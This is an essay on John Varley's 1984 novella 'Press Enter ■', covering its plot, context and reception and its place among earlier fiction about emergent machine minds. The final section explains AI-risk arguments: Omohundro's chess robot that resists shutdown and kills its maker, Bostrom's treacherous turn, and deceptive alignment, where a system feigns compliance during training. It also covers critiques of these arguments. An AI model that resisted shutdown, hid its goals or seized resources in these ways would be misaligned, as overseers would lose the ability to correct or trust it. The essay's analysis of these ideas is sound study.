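# John Varley's "Press Enter ■" as an early picture of uncontrolled emergent AI

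## John Varley, the computers of 1984 and earlier stories of machines that wake up

"Press Enter ■" is a science fiction novella by the American writer John Varley, published in *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* in May 1984. A reclusive war veteran and a young programmer investigate a hacker's death and come to suspect that a mind has formed in the world's connected computers without anyone designing it. Readers still bring up the story in arguments about artificial intelligence, mostly because of this suspected mind. Many writers had imagined such a mind before Varley.

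### Varley and his novella

Varley (1947–2025) grew up in Texas and went to Michigan State University on a scholarship, intending to become a scientist. He lost interest, left before he was twenty and reached San Francisco in time for the summer of 1967. His first published story appeared in 1974. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Varley, John*, he soon looked like the most significant new science fiction writer of the late 1970s. On his blog Flogging Babel (2025), the novelist Michael Swanwick recalls hearing Isaac Asimov predict, as Varley passed them at a convention with a trail of fans, that in ten years everybody would be asking who Isaac Asimov was.

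Much of Varley's early reputation rested on the Eight Worlds stories, in which aliens have driven humanity off the Earth and the survivors, scattered over the Moon and the planets, routinely clone their bodies and change sex. Unlike them, "Press Enter ■" is set in California in the early 1980s, among telephones and computer screens that its readers could have owned.

"Press Enter ■" won the Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for, the Nebula, which professional writers vote for, and the Locus Award, a trade magazine's readers' poll. Another of the five novellas on the 1985 Hugo ballot, "Valentina" by Joseph H. Delaney and Marc Stiegler, is also about a self-aware computer program, so the subject was not obscure. According to Rambles' *John Varley, The John Varley Reader*, Varley joked that only his titles beginning with P won prizes. All three of his Hugo winners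 fit ("The Persistence of Vision", "The Pusher" and "Press Enter ■"). Varley died in December 2025. Glasswings' *John Varley (1947-2025)* (2025) counts fifteen Hugo nominations and lists "Press Enter ■" as one of two novellas that won him all three awards.

### What Varley said about it

For most of his career Varley preferred not to explain his stories. In *The John Varley Reader* (2004), a retrospective collection, he wrote that he still believed they must stand on their own, but that readers might like to know where he was and what he was doing when he wrote them. So he wrote an autobiographical introduction to each story, including "Press Enter ■".

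Varley returned to the novella in his *Introduction*, notes on his Hugo-nominated stories that he finished in January 2020. The black square in the title stands for a computer cursor, and he tried to get people to print it whenever they mentioned the story, "but it was a losing battle". He wrote the novella on an IBM Correcting Selectric, an electric typewriter that he later missed because it offered no distractions and never lost a character. By 1984, 40 to 50 per cent of American authors used word processors, according to an article by Josephine Livingstone in *The New Republic* quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald. In the rest of the note, Varley complains that home computers waste time, and he does not discuss machine minds.

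A few of Varley's remarks on other occasions come closer. In Locus' *John Varley* (2004), an interview three years after the September 11 attacks, he worried that "the whole system" of electricity and communications networks could crash because it was so intricate and had so many weak points. In *Shaun Farrell interviews John Varley* (Farrell, 2005), he said that nobody had a satisfactory account of what consciousness is or where it comes from, and that regulating research would only move it abroad. He was talking about biology at that point. When a Lightspeed interviewer pressed him about the Martians in another story, "Just Another Perfect Day", he answered that with a being beyond human understanding "you can't really know, can you?"

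None of these concerns the novella, and all date from two decades or more after it, so they are weak evidence of a philosophy behind it. Varley himself discouraged that sort of reading. In *An Interview with John Varley, Author of the Recently Released Irontown Blues*, Woodall asked him in 2018 what he had wanted to explore in his latest novel. He replied that he started novels without goals, and that any ideology crept in unconsciously. If he worked the same way in 1984, he did not write "Press Enter ■" as a forecast, and whatever it got right about machines came from his effort to tell a frightening story.

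### Computers in 1984

A home computer of the time was a keyboard that plugged into a television set. The reviewer in SFFaudio's *Review of Press Enter_ by John Varley* owned a Commodore 64 at sixteen and counted it as his prize possession. It had 64 kilobytes of memory, enough for about 65,000 characters, which is too few to hold the text of a novella. People kept programs and documents on floppy disks.

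Banks, universities and government agencies used mainframes, which could fill a room and served many people at once. Each user sat at a terminal, a screen and keyboard with little computing power of its own. Research on shared computers and research on machine intelligence had developed together. According to an account hosted on The WELL, one project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s pursued both "machine-aided cognition" and "multi-access computing" under the initials MAC, because the two fields had not yet separated.

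Telephone lines connected the small machines to the big ones. A modem turned a computer's data into audible tones, and another modem turned the tones back into data at the other end. Cheap modems sent 300 bits a second, or about thirty characters, so a typed page took around a minute. People used them to call bulletin boards, which were home computers that answered the phone and stored messages. The same modem could call a bank's mainframe, and a caller with a stolen or guessed password could log in. The internet linked research and military sites but hardly any homes. The telephone network reached nearly every home, and a reader in 1984 could easily imagine it as one enormous machine.

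The dead neighbour in Varley's novella is a hacker in both senses the word had by 1984. Levy's *Hackers* (2010), a history first published in the same year as the novella, describes people who used the word as a title of honour and believed in sharing, openness and getting their hands on machines whatever it took. Newspapers had begun to use it for intruders, especially after the summer of 1983, when the public learned that teenagers in Milwaukee had dialled into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

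The story is full of the kind of hacker slang that Steele, Woods and colleagues collected in *The Hacker's Dictionary* in 1983. The dead man's name, Kluge, means a clumsy contraption that somehow works. The programmer is called Lisa Foo. The Lisa was an Apple computer, and "foo" is a programmer's placeholder, like x in algebra. One reader on Goodreads' *Press Enter* page, a system administrator for more than thirty years, also connects the names Hal and Osborne with the computer in *2001* and a computer manufacturer. Worlds Without End's *Press Enter []* counts the novella among the earliest science fiction to use this language.

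The title "PRESS ENTER ■" represents a computer screen waiting for someone to act. Most programs of the day showed text and then did nothing until the user pressed the Enter key. The ■ is the cursor, a solid block that often blinked and marked where the next character would go.

*press enter by john varley* (2015), a blog essay, reports that Orson Scott Card praised the story as believable, while a later critic, Strahan, thought it had dated badly. The essay sides with Strahan, suggesting that 8-bit computers in a story about artificial intelligence may now strain belief. That seems a fair complaint about the hardware, but it matters less for the plot, which depends more on how many machines are connected than on how good any one of them is.

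### Emergence

The idea behind that plot is emergence, in which a large system develops a property that none of its parts has and nobody put there. In a traffic jam, for example, every car moves forward or stands still. Yet without any driver planning it, the jam can move backwards along the road for an hour as cars leave at the front and others join at the back.

Writers who wanted a machine to wake up by itself usually reasoned from the brain. Billions of nerve cells together can think although a single one cannot, so thought seems to come from their number and connections. Telephone exchanges and computers also consist of simple switches, so by this reasoning a mind would appear once enough of them were connected. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of machines. A network of *n* machines has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 499,500 for a thousand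 machines and nearly 500 billion for a million.

The argument is weak because a count of connections leaves out what the connections do. Natural selection shaped the wiring of brains over hundreds of millions of years, because animals with worse wiring left fewer offspring. No similar process shaped the telephone system, which engineers built only to connect calls. Even if a network did become intelligent, emergence would not give it any wishes, and it might not care whether somebody switched it off. Authors who used the idea therefore had to decide what the network would want, and those before Varley gave quite different answers.

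### The earlier machines

Machine minds were an old subject in fiction by 1984. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Computers* cites an early mechanical brain in Edward Page Mitchell's "The Ablest Man in the World" (1879), and notes that artificial brains in the early pulp magazines, from the 1920s on, tended to go mad and turn on their makers. It also singles out Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which put linked computers with screens and keyboards into ordinary homes. Four later stories are closest to Varley's.

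In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), satellites link the world's telephone exchanges into one system, and soon afterwards every telephone on Earth rings at once. A group of engineers work out too late that they have accidentally built a brain, with exchanges for nerve cells, and that the ringing was its birth cry. It has no plan, and tries out the systems civilisation has wired together as a baby tries out its limbs.

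In Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a machine also wakes up once it has enough parts, but the story is more cheerful. The authorities who govern a lunar colony keep adding hardware to their central computer until it has more artificial nerve cells than a person has real ones. Only its repairman notices that it has become conscious, and he names it Mike. Mike wants company and good jokes. It joins the colonists' revolution largely because its new friends are in it, and its control of the colony's machinery allows them to win.

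Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) starts with a program rather than a large collection of hardware. A student writes it to break into mainframes over telephone lines, and gives it something like hunger, so that it seeks more memory, and something like fear, so that it avoids detection. The program spreads from machine to machine and at some point becomes aware that it exists. P-1 wants to survive and to find the student again. It is dangerous because it keeps following its original instructions with far more intelligence than the student had in mind.

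Vernor Vinge, who would write an influential essay on superhuman intelligence in 1993, published *True Names* in 1981. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world where a newcomer, the Mailman, communicates only in text and only after long delays. He recruits followers, takes control of databases and claims credit for a revolution in Venezuela. Some of the hackers suspect he is an alien. The Mailman turns out to be a program from a US National Security Agency research project, meant to protect government systems. Somebody left it running by mistake, and it slowly grew. The delays hid that it could not yet pass for a human in live conversation.

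Varley told Locus that he had read everything Heinlein ever wrote and that it had probably influenced all of his own work. He must also have known that *True Names* existed, because it was on the Hugo ballot for best novella in 1982 alongside his "Blue Champagne", but that does not show that he had read it. The only evidence that he knew Clarke's or Ryan's work is its resemblance to his own.

By 1984, science fiction had already described a mind that arises from sheer numbers of connections, one that spreads by telephone and defends itself, and one that hides from the people hunting it, so the Goodreads readers who credit Varley with the idea are mistaken. Classics of Science Fiction's *True Names and Press Enter* (2019) describes both Vinge's novella and Varley's as horror stories about an intelligence "emerging out of the internet". That description fits Varley's better. Vinge's Mailman,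 like P-1, was programmed for a purpose before it developed ambitions, while nobody programmed Varley's network intelligence or gave it a purpose, if his characters are right about it.

Varley mostly changed the point of view. Vinge's hackers put sensors on their skulls and walk about inside the data as warlocks. Classics of Science Fiction points out that Varley's characters sit at terminals for hours and have to piece everything together from what comes up on the screen, which the essay says makes the machine far scarier. Clarke's engineers diagnose their machine in an evening's conversation and Heinlein's repairman can ask Mike what it wants, but Victor and Lisa have to guess. A commenter under the same essay calls Varley's machine "unknowable and godlike but uninterested in humanity". That lack of interest is new among these five stories, since Mike and P-1 both want somebody to talk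 to, and even the Mailman wants followers.

### The Central Computer

Eight years later, in his novel *Steel Beach* (1992), Varley wrote about a machine of nearly the opposite kind, the Central Computer, which was built deliberately. It runs human society on the Moon about two centuries after aliens took the Earth, and it acts as government, law court, reference library and personal friend to every citizen. Hildy Johnson, a newspaper reporter who has attempted suicide more than once, talks to it and can do so at any time.

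Hildy eventually meets people who have learned to live on the lunar surface without spacesuits and are hiding from the Central Computer. It has been secretly experimenting on its citizens and trying to clone the dead, which would, among other things, let it undo Hildy's suicides. It sends soldiers against the hidden community, but the raid fails. As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes, rebellion against a more or less kindly machine ruler has long been common in the genre. *Steel Beach* belongs to that tradition much more than "Press Enter ■" does. People gave the Central Computer its power openly, and much of the harm it does comes from trying to keep them alive.

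## What happens in the novella and what it shows of the machine

The characters in "Press Enter ■" have to infer what the machine is doing from three bodies, a few programs, some bank records and a telephone call, whereas Hildy Johnson can ask the Central Computer directly. Varley (May 1984) tells the story through Victor Apfel, who is fifty and lives alone in Los Angeles. North Korean captors interrogated him during the Korean War. He came home with a fractured skull and epilepsy, and has been a recluse for thirty years.

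### Kluge's death

One August evening a synthetic voice on Victor's telephone offers him a reward to go next door to Charles Kluge's house and "do what needs to be done". He finds Kluge shot dead at a keyboard, in a house with almost nothing in it but computers. After the police arrive, Victor touches a key, a prompt to run a program appears on the screen, and Osborne, the detective, presses Enter. The program is a suicide note written as a crude video game, with falling pills, a hymn and a little man who shoots himself. It also prints Kluge's will, which lists the neighbours' secrets, from padded tax returns to adultery, and leaves the house to Victor as the only one who deserves it. Anonymous letters, whose sender is never identified, then spread the same secrets, and one husband shoots his wife.

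Osborne suspects murder as soon as he hears the computer play a hymn. He also finds that Kluge hardly appears in any records. The power company supplied his electricity for years without billing him, and the telephone company installed an exchange in his house but has no record of it. Only a grocer who keeps paper receipts has heard of him.

The California Institute of Technology sends Lisa Foo to help. She is twenty-five, a refugee from Saigon who spent two years getting through Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. She telephones people who worked with computers in the 1950s and 1960s, asks who the best of them were, and looks for a name that has vanished from every file. She finds Patrick William Gavin, who faked his death in 1967.

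Lisa also compares the suicide note with Kluge's other programs. His were brilliant but messy, full of routines he never cleared out, while the note has no wasted lines. She concludes that somebody else wrote it, although the will inside it is Kluge's own work. The best evidence of murder in the story is this one expert's opinion about style, and Lisa expects that no court will accept such evidence for another ten years.

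### Lisa's argument about a mind in the network

Victor and Lisa become lovers, and one night he asks her whether computers might take over. She answers that the people who run them already have. Then she tells him what Kluge had been working on before he died. Her account goes roughly like this:

1. A transistor is not a nerve cell, so piling up transistors will never produce awareness, even with a quintillion of them.
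2. A cheap home computer is more complex than a nerve cell, so it might make a better building block, though the two are hard to compare at all.
3. Nerve cells and computers do have one thing in common, which is that they pass messages to many others of their kind.
4. With a modem, Lisa's computer can reach a million others, and together they hold more information than humanity could ever cope with.
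5. Awareness might therefore depend on how many computers there are in the network, whatever the size of each one.

Lisa calls this a new angle on the old "critical mass" idea, named after the amount of uranium needed to sustain a chain reaction. She is describing a question that Kluge had asked, though it is easy to remember the passage as her own theory of the murders. When Victor asks what Kluge concluded, she says she doesn't know, because he was just getting started. She never suggests that such a mind killed Kluge.

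Her figures are unreliable. Lisa was ten during the Tet offensive of 1968, so the story takes place in about 1983. In *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, Lottor (1992) counted 562 computers on the internet in August 1983 and 1,024 in October 1984. Even in January 1992 the count was 727,000, below Lisa's million, though Lottor regarded these numbers as minimums.

Lisa's modem could dial any computer that answered a telephone, whether or not it was on the internet. She is also right that there are now millions of computers. Kominski (1988), in *Computer Use in the United States*, reported that more than 15 million American adults owned home computers in 1984. The Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* gives the share of households with a computer that year as 8 per cent. But few home computers were set up to answer calls, and the wristwatches and microwave timers that she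 also counts were not connected to anything.

Lisa says of the brain that "there are trillions of them", and it isn't clear whether she means nerve cells or the connections between them. Her figure is too high for cells. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence supports only a range of about 61 to 99 billion, although one estimate published in 1981 reached a trillion. She is closer if she means connections. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, cites a textbook figure of around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. Estimates of the number per cell run from 1,000 to about 30,000, so the true total could be more than ten times the textbook figure.

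If Lisa really can reach a million machines, a brain with 86 billion cells still has 86,000 times as many parts. A million machines can form about 500 billion pairs, which is one two-hundredth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. If the network grew to about 14 million machines, it would have as many possible pairs as the brain has synapses. Fourteen million is not far from the number of home computers that existed at the time.

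But two computers are connected by telephone only while a call lasts, whereas a synapse is always there. With one line each, a million machines can hold at most 500,000 calls at a time, or one for every 200 million synapses. At 300 bits a second, those calls would together carry 150 million bits a second in each direction, about what one household's broadband line can carry today.

Lisa's reasoning also has a problem apart from the numbers. Transistors inside a computer are already connected, so if a quintillion of them cannot think, she needs to explain why dividing them among separate computers linked by telephone would change that. The amount of information in the network does not help her argument much either, since a library contains more than any of its readers will ever know and does not think.

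Victor takes the idea more seriously than Lisa does and asks whether such a mind would run people's lives. She doubts it, and sees no reason why it should care about people or even notice them, any more than people notice the cells in their bodies. Victor says he more or less forgot about the idea after that.

### The deaths of Lisa and Osborne

The coroner rules Kluge's death a suicide, and Lisa buys the house with the help of a bribe. She keeps exploring the systems Kluge used to break into. He had worked out a way to start a third world war, apparently as an exercise. When she reaches the edges of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), a watchdog program detects her. She pulls out, spends five hours making sure it did not follow her, and starts wiping Kluge's discs with a magnet. She now thinks these agencies are the most likely killers. Kluge had helped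 design the NSA's biggest installations and had been poking around in them for years.

While Victor is helping Lisa, a screen begins to hiss and flicker. He thinks he sees something three-dimensional forming on it. Lisa covers his eyes, but he has one seizure after another and spends two weeks in hospital. When he recovers, she visits him, says that the job is finished and nobody has found out, and offers to marry him.

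That night, alone in Kluge's kitchen, she disables the safety locks on the microwave oven and puts her head inside. She dies in hospital some time later. A suicide note is printed on her T-shirt, which was ordered from a shop in Westwood three days earlier. The note says she could not cope with Victor's problems. Neither Victor nor Osborne believes she wrote it, though Osborne is sure nobody else entered the house.

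The two men go back for another look and find a computer switched on, with a prompt to press Enter to know more. Osborne presses it. The words "YOU LOOKED" appear and the screen flickers. Victor then finds himself in his garage, partway through a suicide attempt he cannot remember starting. He saves himself, but Osborne has gone home and shot himself.

Victor has Kluge's house stripped bare and throws out everything he owns that resembles a computer. Then his telephone rings. After the dial tone stops, he hears silence, faint echoes of other people's conversations, and behind them something "infinitely more distant and cool". He promises to tell nobody anything and declares that Kluge, Lisa and Osborne all committed suicide, and the line clicks off. He makes this false confession without being asked, although he had refused to sign one in Korea.

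He gets rid of the telephone, chops the power line off his roof with an axe and pulls the wiring out of the walls, because Lisa told him that it can carry signals. He now lives by candlelight, grows most of his food and endures his seizures when they happen. But he still needs water for the garden, and in the last line he wonders whether the machine could come through the pipes.

### What the evidence supports

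The network intelligence never appears or explains itself. Four features lead readers to compare it with the machines in later arguments about AI, though the evidence for them is not all of the same kind.

| Feature | What happens | What Lisa infers | What Victor fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesigned origin | Nothing that happens reveals where it came from, or proves that it exists | Kluge was asking whether linked computers could become aware | Something grew at the NSA, by design or by accident, or perhaps somewhere else |
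| Concealment | Three deaths pass for suicides, and nobody sees an intruder | A very skilled person killed Kluge and forged his note | It will kill to stay unknown |
| Buying cooperation | Kluge and Lisa pay people | Bribery works, and costs surprisingly little | Nothing of this kind |
| People as tools or threats | Kluge and Lisa die after probing secret systems, Osborne after pressing Enter | Such a mind might not notice people at all | It crushes people as he would brush away a mosquito |

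The idea that nobody designed the machine, which the story is best known for, has the weakest support in the text. Kluge raised it as a question, Lisa repeated it sceptically, and Victor connected it with the deaths only after she died. Even he admits he doesn't know whether the NSA built the machine on purpose.

Concealment is much better supported, at least if Lisa is right about the style of the first note. In that case somebody or something forged it, and probably the one on the T-shirt as well. If the shirt note was forged too, the order for the shirt suggests at least three days of planning. But a careful hider would hardly leave a tempting message on a screen after the police had closed the case, or phone the last witness. "YOU LOOKED" may not even need a mind behind it, since Lisa has already described the booby traps in the programs she was breaking into, and imitates one of them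 shouting "You looked, you looked, you dirty crook!"

The $700,083.04 that arrived in Victor's bank account on the day Kluge died is fairly clearly a legacy from Kluge, rather than an attempt by the machine to buy a witness. A Chicago law firm explained that the money came from a Delaware company that Victor's parents had founded in 1933 to provide for his old age, but they had never been rich, and the whole history was forged. Lisa found the payment in Kluge's own records, on the first disc she decoded, and the will that names Victor as heir is in Kluge's style. Because Kluge was murdered, he could not have timed the deposit himself. Lisa believed, however, that he had been preparing to die, and his computers could have released the money once he was dead.

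The other payments also come from people. Kluge wanted a page torn out of the county's property records, so he picked petty criminals from police files and posted each one a cheque for a thousand dollars, with an offer of twice that for the job. Three ignored him. Little Billy Phipps accepted and worked for him for years without learning who he was. A machine without hands might act in the world this way. Varley worked out the scheme in some detail but gave it to a human being. Nobody in the story knowingly takes the machine's money, and if the machine ordered Lisa's T-shirt, it did so as an ordinary customer.

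The pattern of deaths fits the idea that the machine, if there is one, notices people who investigate it and treats them as threats. Everyone who dies had gone looking for it, and Victor is left alone after promising to stop. His comparison with a mosquito fits less well, because a mind that never noticed what it crushed would not forge notes or telephone a survivor. Lisa's guess that it would ignore people has the same weakness, although she made it before most of this happened.

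### Other readings

When he brings Victor a copy of Lisa's note, Osborne sees a problem with the theory that a secret agency killed Kluge. Government killers would have taken Kluge's computers away and never let Lisa near them. Osborne's death makes the theory even harder to believe, because the agents would need a way to make a healthy policeman shoot himself by showing him a screen. The events would fit better if an agency had built a machine that could do this and then lost control of it, which Victor half believes.

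Or Victor may be an unreliable narrator. Flickering light gives him seizures, and a candle sets one off well before anything strange appears on a screen. While Lisa is dying in hospital, he takes so many tranquillisers that he remembers helping her stack severed heads in Cambodia, where he never was. The blog essay *press enter by john varley* considers this possibility but finds that the story never really leads the reader to believe it. That seems right for the deaths, since several policemen watched Kluge's note run, neighbours saw the fire in his kitchen, and the newspaper reported Osborne's suicide. But only Victor heard the breathing on the telephone line, so he may have imagined it.

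In *The Life Cycle of Cyborgs*, an essay in the 1999 collection *Cybersexualities*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes the story as a phobic reaction to being connected to the network, which it treats as "an unbearable form of intimacy". She thinks the connection begins with the automated call on the first page. Her reading explains the ending better than any theory about the killer does, because fear of computers alone would not lead Victor to remove his plumbing. It fits the middle of the story less well, where intimacy with Lisa makes Victor feel warm for the first time in thirty years. He cuts himself off after losing her, so grief may explain his use of the axe just as well as phobia does.

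Some reviewers have found the fear unconvincing. The Kirkus review of *Future on Ice* (1998), an anthology in which Orson Scott Card reprinted the story, labels it "computer paranoia". Speculiction (2022) calls the premise "more paranoia than reality" and doubts that the story will last. SFFaudio's reviewer thinks it now reads like historical fiction, and Strahan similarly found it dated. A review titled *The John Varley Reader, John Varley* agrees with Card that it has kept its immediacy. The reviewers may be judging different things, since the home computers and Lisa's sums have aged badly but the forged records and anonymous cheques would need little updating.

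Donna Haraway, a theorist of science and feminism, objects to how Lisa dies. Haraway had earlier drawn on Varley's living world Gaea for her idea of the cyborg, a being that mixes organism and machine. Lisa might have been a cyborg too, with her computers and the breast implants she bought as soon as she was safe in the West. Varley has her survive the Khmer Rouge and then describes at length how the oven and the fire ruin her body, the implants in particular. In *The Promises of Monsters*, which *Cybersexualities* also includes, Haraway calls this "excessive destruction". According to a passage from the book *Beyond the Cyborg*, reproduced in Circo del Herrero Series' *On SF & Donna Haraway*, this destruction drove Haraway to rewrite Lisa, and she wanted to give her a "non-ending" instead of a happy one.

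Her complaint is about Varley, but it also matters to anyone who reads the story as a picture of a dangerous machine. Kluge and Osborne each die by a single shot. Lisa's death is much worse, and nothing the network intelligence could want, whether secrecy or being left alone, requires that. The cruelty is there because Varley was writing a horror story, so it is poor evidence of what such a machine would be like.

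## Later arguments that machines would hide their aims and seek power

Nine years after Varley's novella, Vernor Vinge treated a waking network as a serious possibility in a paper for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways in which something more intelligent than people might come to exist. Researchers could build it deliberately, or biologists could improve the human brain. People could become so closely joined to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or large networks, along with their users, might "wake up". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

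Vinge thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers, who might only have been "tweaking some parameters". If enough everyday objects contained networked computers, they might all seem to have woken together. Lisa similarly counts wristwatches and microwave timers, so the novella already included the ideas that AI could emerge from everyday computers and that its emergence would be unexpected.

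Nobody in "Press Enter ■" suggests that the network intelligence is improving itself, which was the part that mattered most to Vinge. He expected a mind cleverer than people to design a still cleverer one, and so on at increasing speed, until nobody could predict what came next. He called that point the Singularity. Vinge's network also includes its users, whereas Varley's people are outside the machine and at most a nuisance to it. Vinge's example was Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, whose "group mind" helped administrators keep their computers running.

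In his essay, Vinge doesn't say what a network would want if it woke up, and Varley leaves the same question open in his novella. Vinge had imagined one answer a year earlier in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which an AI wakes after five billion years and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, absorbs millions of civilisations.

### Where a goal could come from

A system with a goal needs a way to compare the current state of things with the desired one and act on the difference. A thermostat does this with a sensor, a switch and a wire. Adding more telephones or computers to a network does not provide such a mechanism.

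A network that nobody designed might still acquire a goal in two ways. It could inherit a goal from one of its parts, such as the watchdog program Lisa runs into, which looks for intruders. Or something like natural selection could favor programs within it that copy themselves and escape deletion. Either would give Varley's machine a reason to hide and to attack people who came looking for it. But no character proposes either explanation, and neither would explain the machine's wishes by the number of its connections.

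### The chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro avoided the problem by starting with a system that already has a goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced systems of any design would develop certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, which Omohundro posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the argument goes roughly like this:

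1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.
2. An improvement to its own software helps with everything it does afterwards, so it has a reason to study and improve itself.
3. A change that accidentally altered the goal would turn all its later work against what it wants now. It therefore has a reason to make the goal explicit and protect it.
4. A system that somebody has switched off achieves nothing, so it has a reason to stay on.
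5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more time, space, energy and matter. The system has a reason to acquire them, and none to care who loses them unless that is part of the goal.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot resists being unplugged, robs banks to pay for chess tutors and finally kills the roboticist. Invented figures can show why it would resist. Suppose it could win 1,000 games a year for ten years, but there is an even chance that the roboticist will unplug it for good tomorrow. It can then expect about 5,000 wins, and preventing the unplugging would raise that to 10,000.

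- If it does nothing, it can expect 5,000 wins.
- If it guards the plug, and the roboticist then has only a one-in-five chance of stopping it some other way, it can expect 8,000.
- If it also gets hold of money for tutors and faster computers, and so wins 1,250 games a year, it can expect 10,000.
- If it also kills the roboticist, nobody is left to stop it, and it can expect 12,500.

Murdering the roboticist is the robot's best plan because its goal counts only chess games. It needs no hatred of the roboticist or fear of death. If the goal also counted a death as the loss of a million games, the murder would be absurd. Omohundro proposed a remedy along these lines. He wanted designers to build in cooperative goals and society to back them up with laws.

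If a failed attack would lead to the robot's destruction, the robot gains by trying to kill the roboticist only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. Below that, it does better with the 10,000 wins it can expect anyway.

Everyone who dies in "Press Enter ■" had gone looking for the machine, and a machine protecting itself for the reasons Omohundro gives might well have killed them. Varley described this pattern 24 years before the Memphis talk, but he didn't give the machine a goal that would explain it. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself so that it can keep playing chess. The network intelligence, as far as anyone can tell, only wants people to leave it alone, and it doesn't seem to collect money or computers. It also lets Victor live in return for a promise, although killing him would be safer unless a fourth suicide attracted attention.

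### Bostrom's two theses

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a sufficiently intelligent agent has reasons to survive, keep its final goal unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources, whatever that goal is.

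A machine with a modest goal may still seek more resources. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but if using resources has no downside and the machine has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

Bostrom qualified his argument in several ways. An agent with strong rivals might find that expansion takes more resources than it is worth, and knowing its reasons wouldn't be enough to predict its actions. Software that can copy itself might have little reason to preserve any one copy. That would explain why nothing happens when Victor has Kluge's house stripped, since a mind spread over a whole network would lose little if a few computers were removed.

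Lisa sees no reason why a mind in the network should care about people, a view close to the orthogonality thesis, and she finds this fairly reassuring. Bostrom sees the same indifference as the danger: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Three people die in the novella, but no character works out how the indifferent mind in Lisa's theory could have caused their deaths, though Victor comes closest when he brings up the mosquito.

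### Good behaviour as a disguise

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered when such a machine would act. The extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* begins with driverless trucks and military drones that sometimes kill people by mistake. As better software reduces these mistakes, the public concludes that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sealed environment, where it behaves very well, so they release it. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for what happens next, when the AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to attack and does so without warning.

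The chess robot shows how a machine can start to attack without its goal changing. It behaves just like a harmless robot while its chance of killing the roboticist is below 80 per cent, and attacks once the chance is higher.

Bostrom warned against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might malfunction in some reassuring way and let its makers shut it down, so that they would trust its successor more. Or it might have no hidden plan at first. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy could do so through honest work for years, until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

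"Press Enter ■" has no treacherous turn, because the network intelligence never cooperates with anyone and nobody has tested or trusted it. The closest thing is the lull before Lisa's death, when she tells Victor that nobody has found out, although somebody or something has already ordered the T-shirt.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described how machine learning might produce a system that hides its aims. Developers of modern AI score what a system does and have an automatic process adjust it to raise the score, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if this produced a system whose goal differed from the one the developers were scoring. If the system understood its situation, it would have a reason to score well, because a low score would lead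 to an adjustment that might remove its goal. They called this deceptive alignment.

Their example is a robot on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It will make five trips, and the developers can adjust it only after the first two. If it heads for B straight away, they change its goal, and it gets to B once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the other three. However long the training lasts, pretending gets the robot to B more often as long as more than one trip follows training.

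According to Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires three things:

1. The system cares about what happens after its next adjustment.
2. It knows that something is selecting it for a particular goal, and roughly what that goal is.
3. It expects the threat of adjustment to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

The network intelligence might meet the first condition, but the other two don't apply because nobody is training it. It hides its existence, while a deceptively aligned system works in full view of its developers and hides its aims. This is probably the biggest difference between the novella and the later arguments. Victor could at least try to escape by pulling out his wires, but people would have adopted a deceptively aligned system because it was useful.

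### Does instrumental convergence hold?

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence can support such strong conclusions. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, agrees that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would have certain biases, such as towards leaving less to chance, but does not find that it would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

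Thorstad accepts that power is useful. He points out that money is useful too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The chess robot has no other goals to restrain it only because Omohundro gave it a single goal.

Thorstad also criticises a mathematical version of the argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a much simplified form, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its preferences are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will want to stay on three times out of four. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has twenty states, then by the same reasoning the agent will choose it 20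 times out of 23. So either dangerous machines are easy to make harmless, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict behaviour. Thorstad thinks that real systems get their values from training, which may be quite likely to produce values that would almost never be drawn at random.

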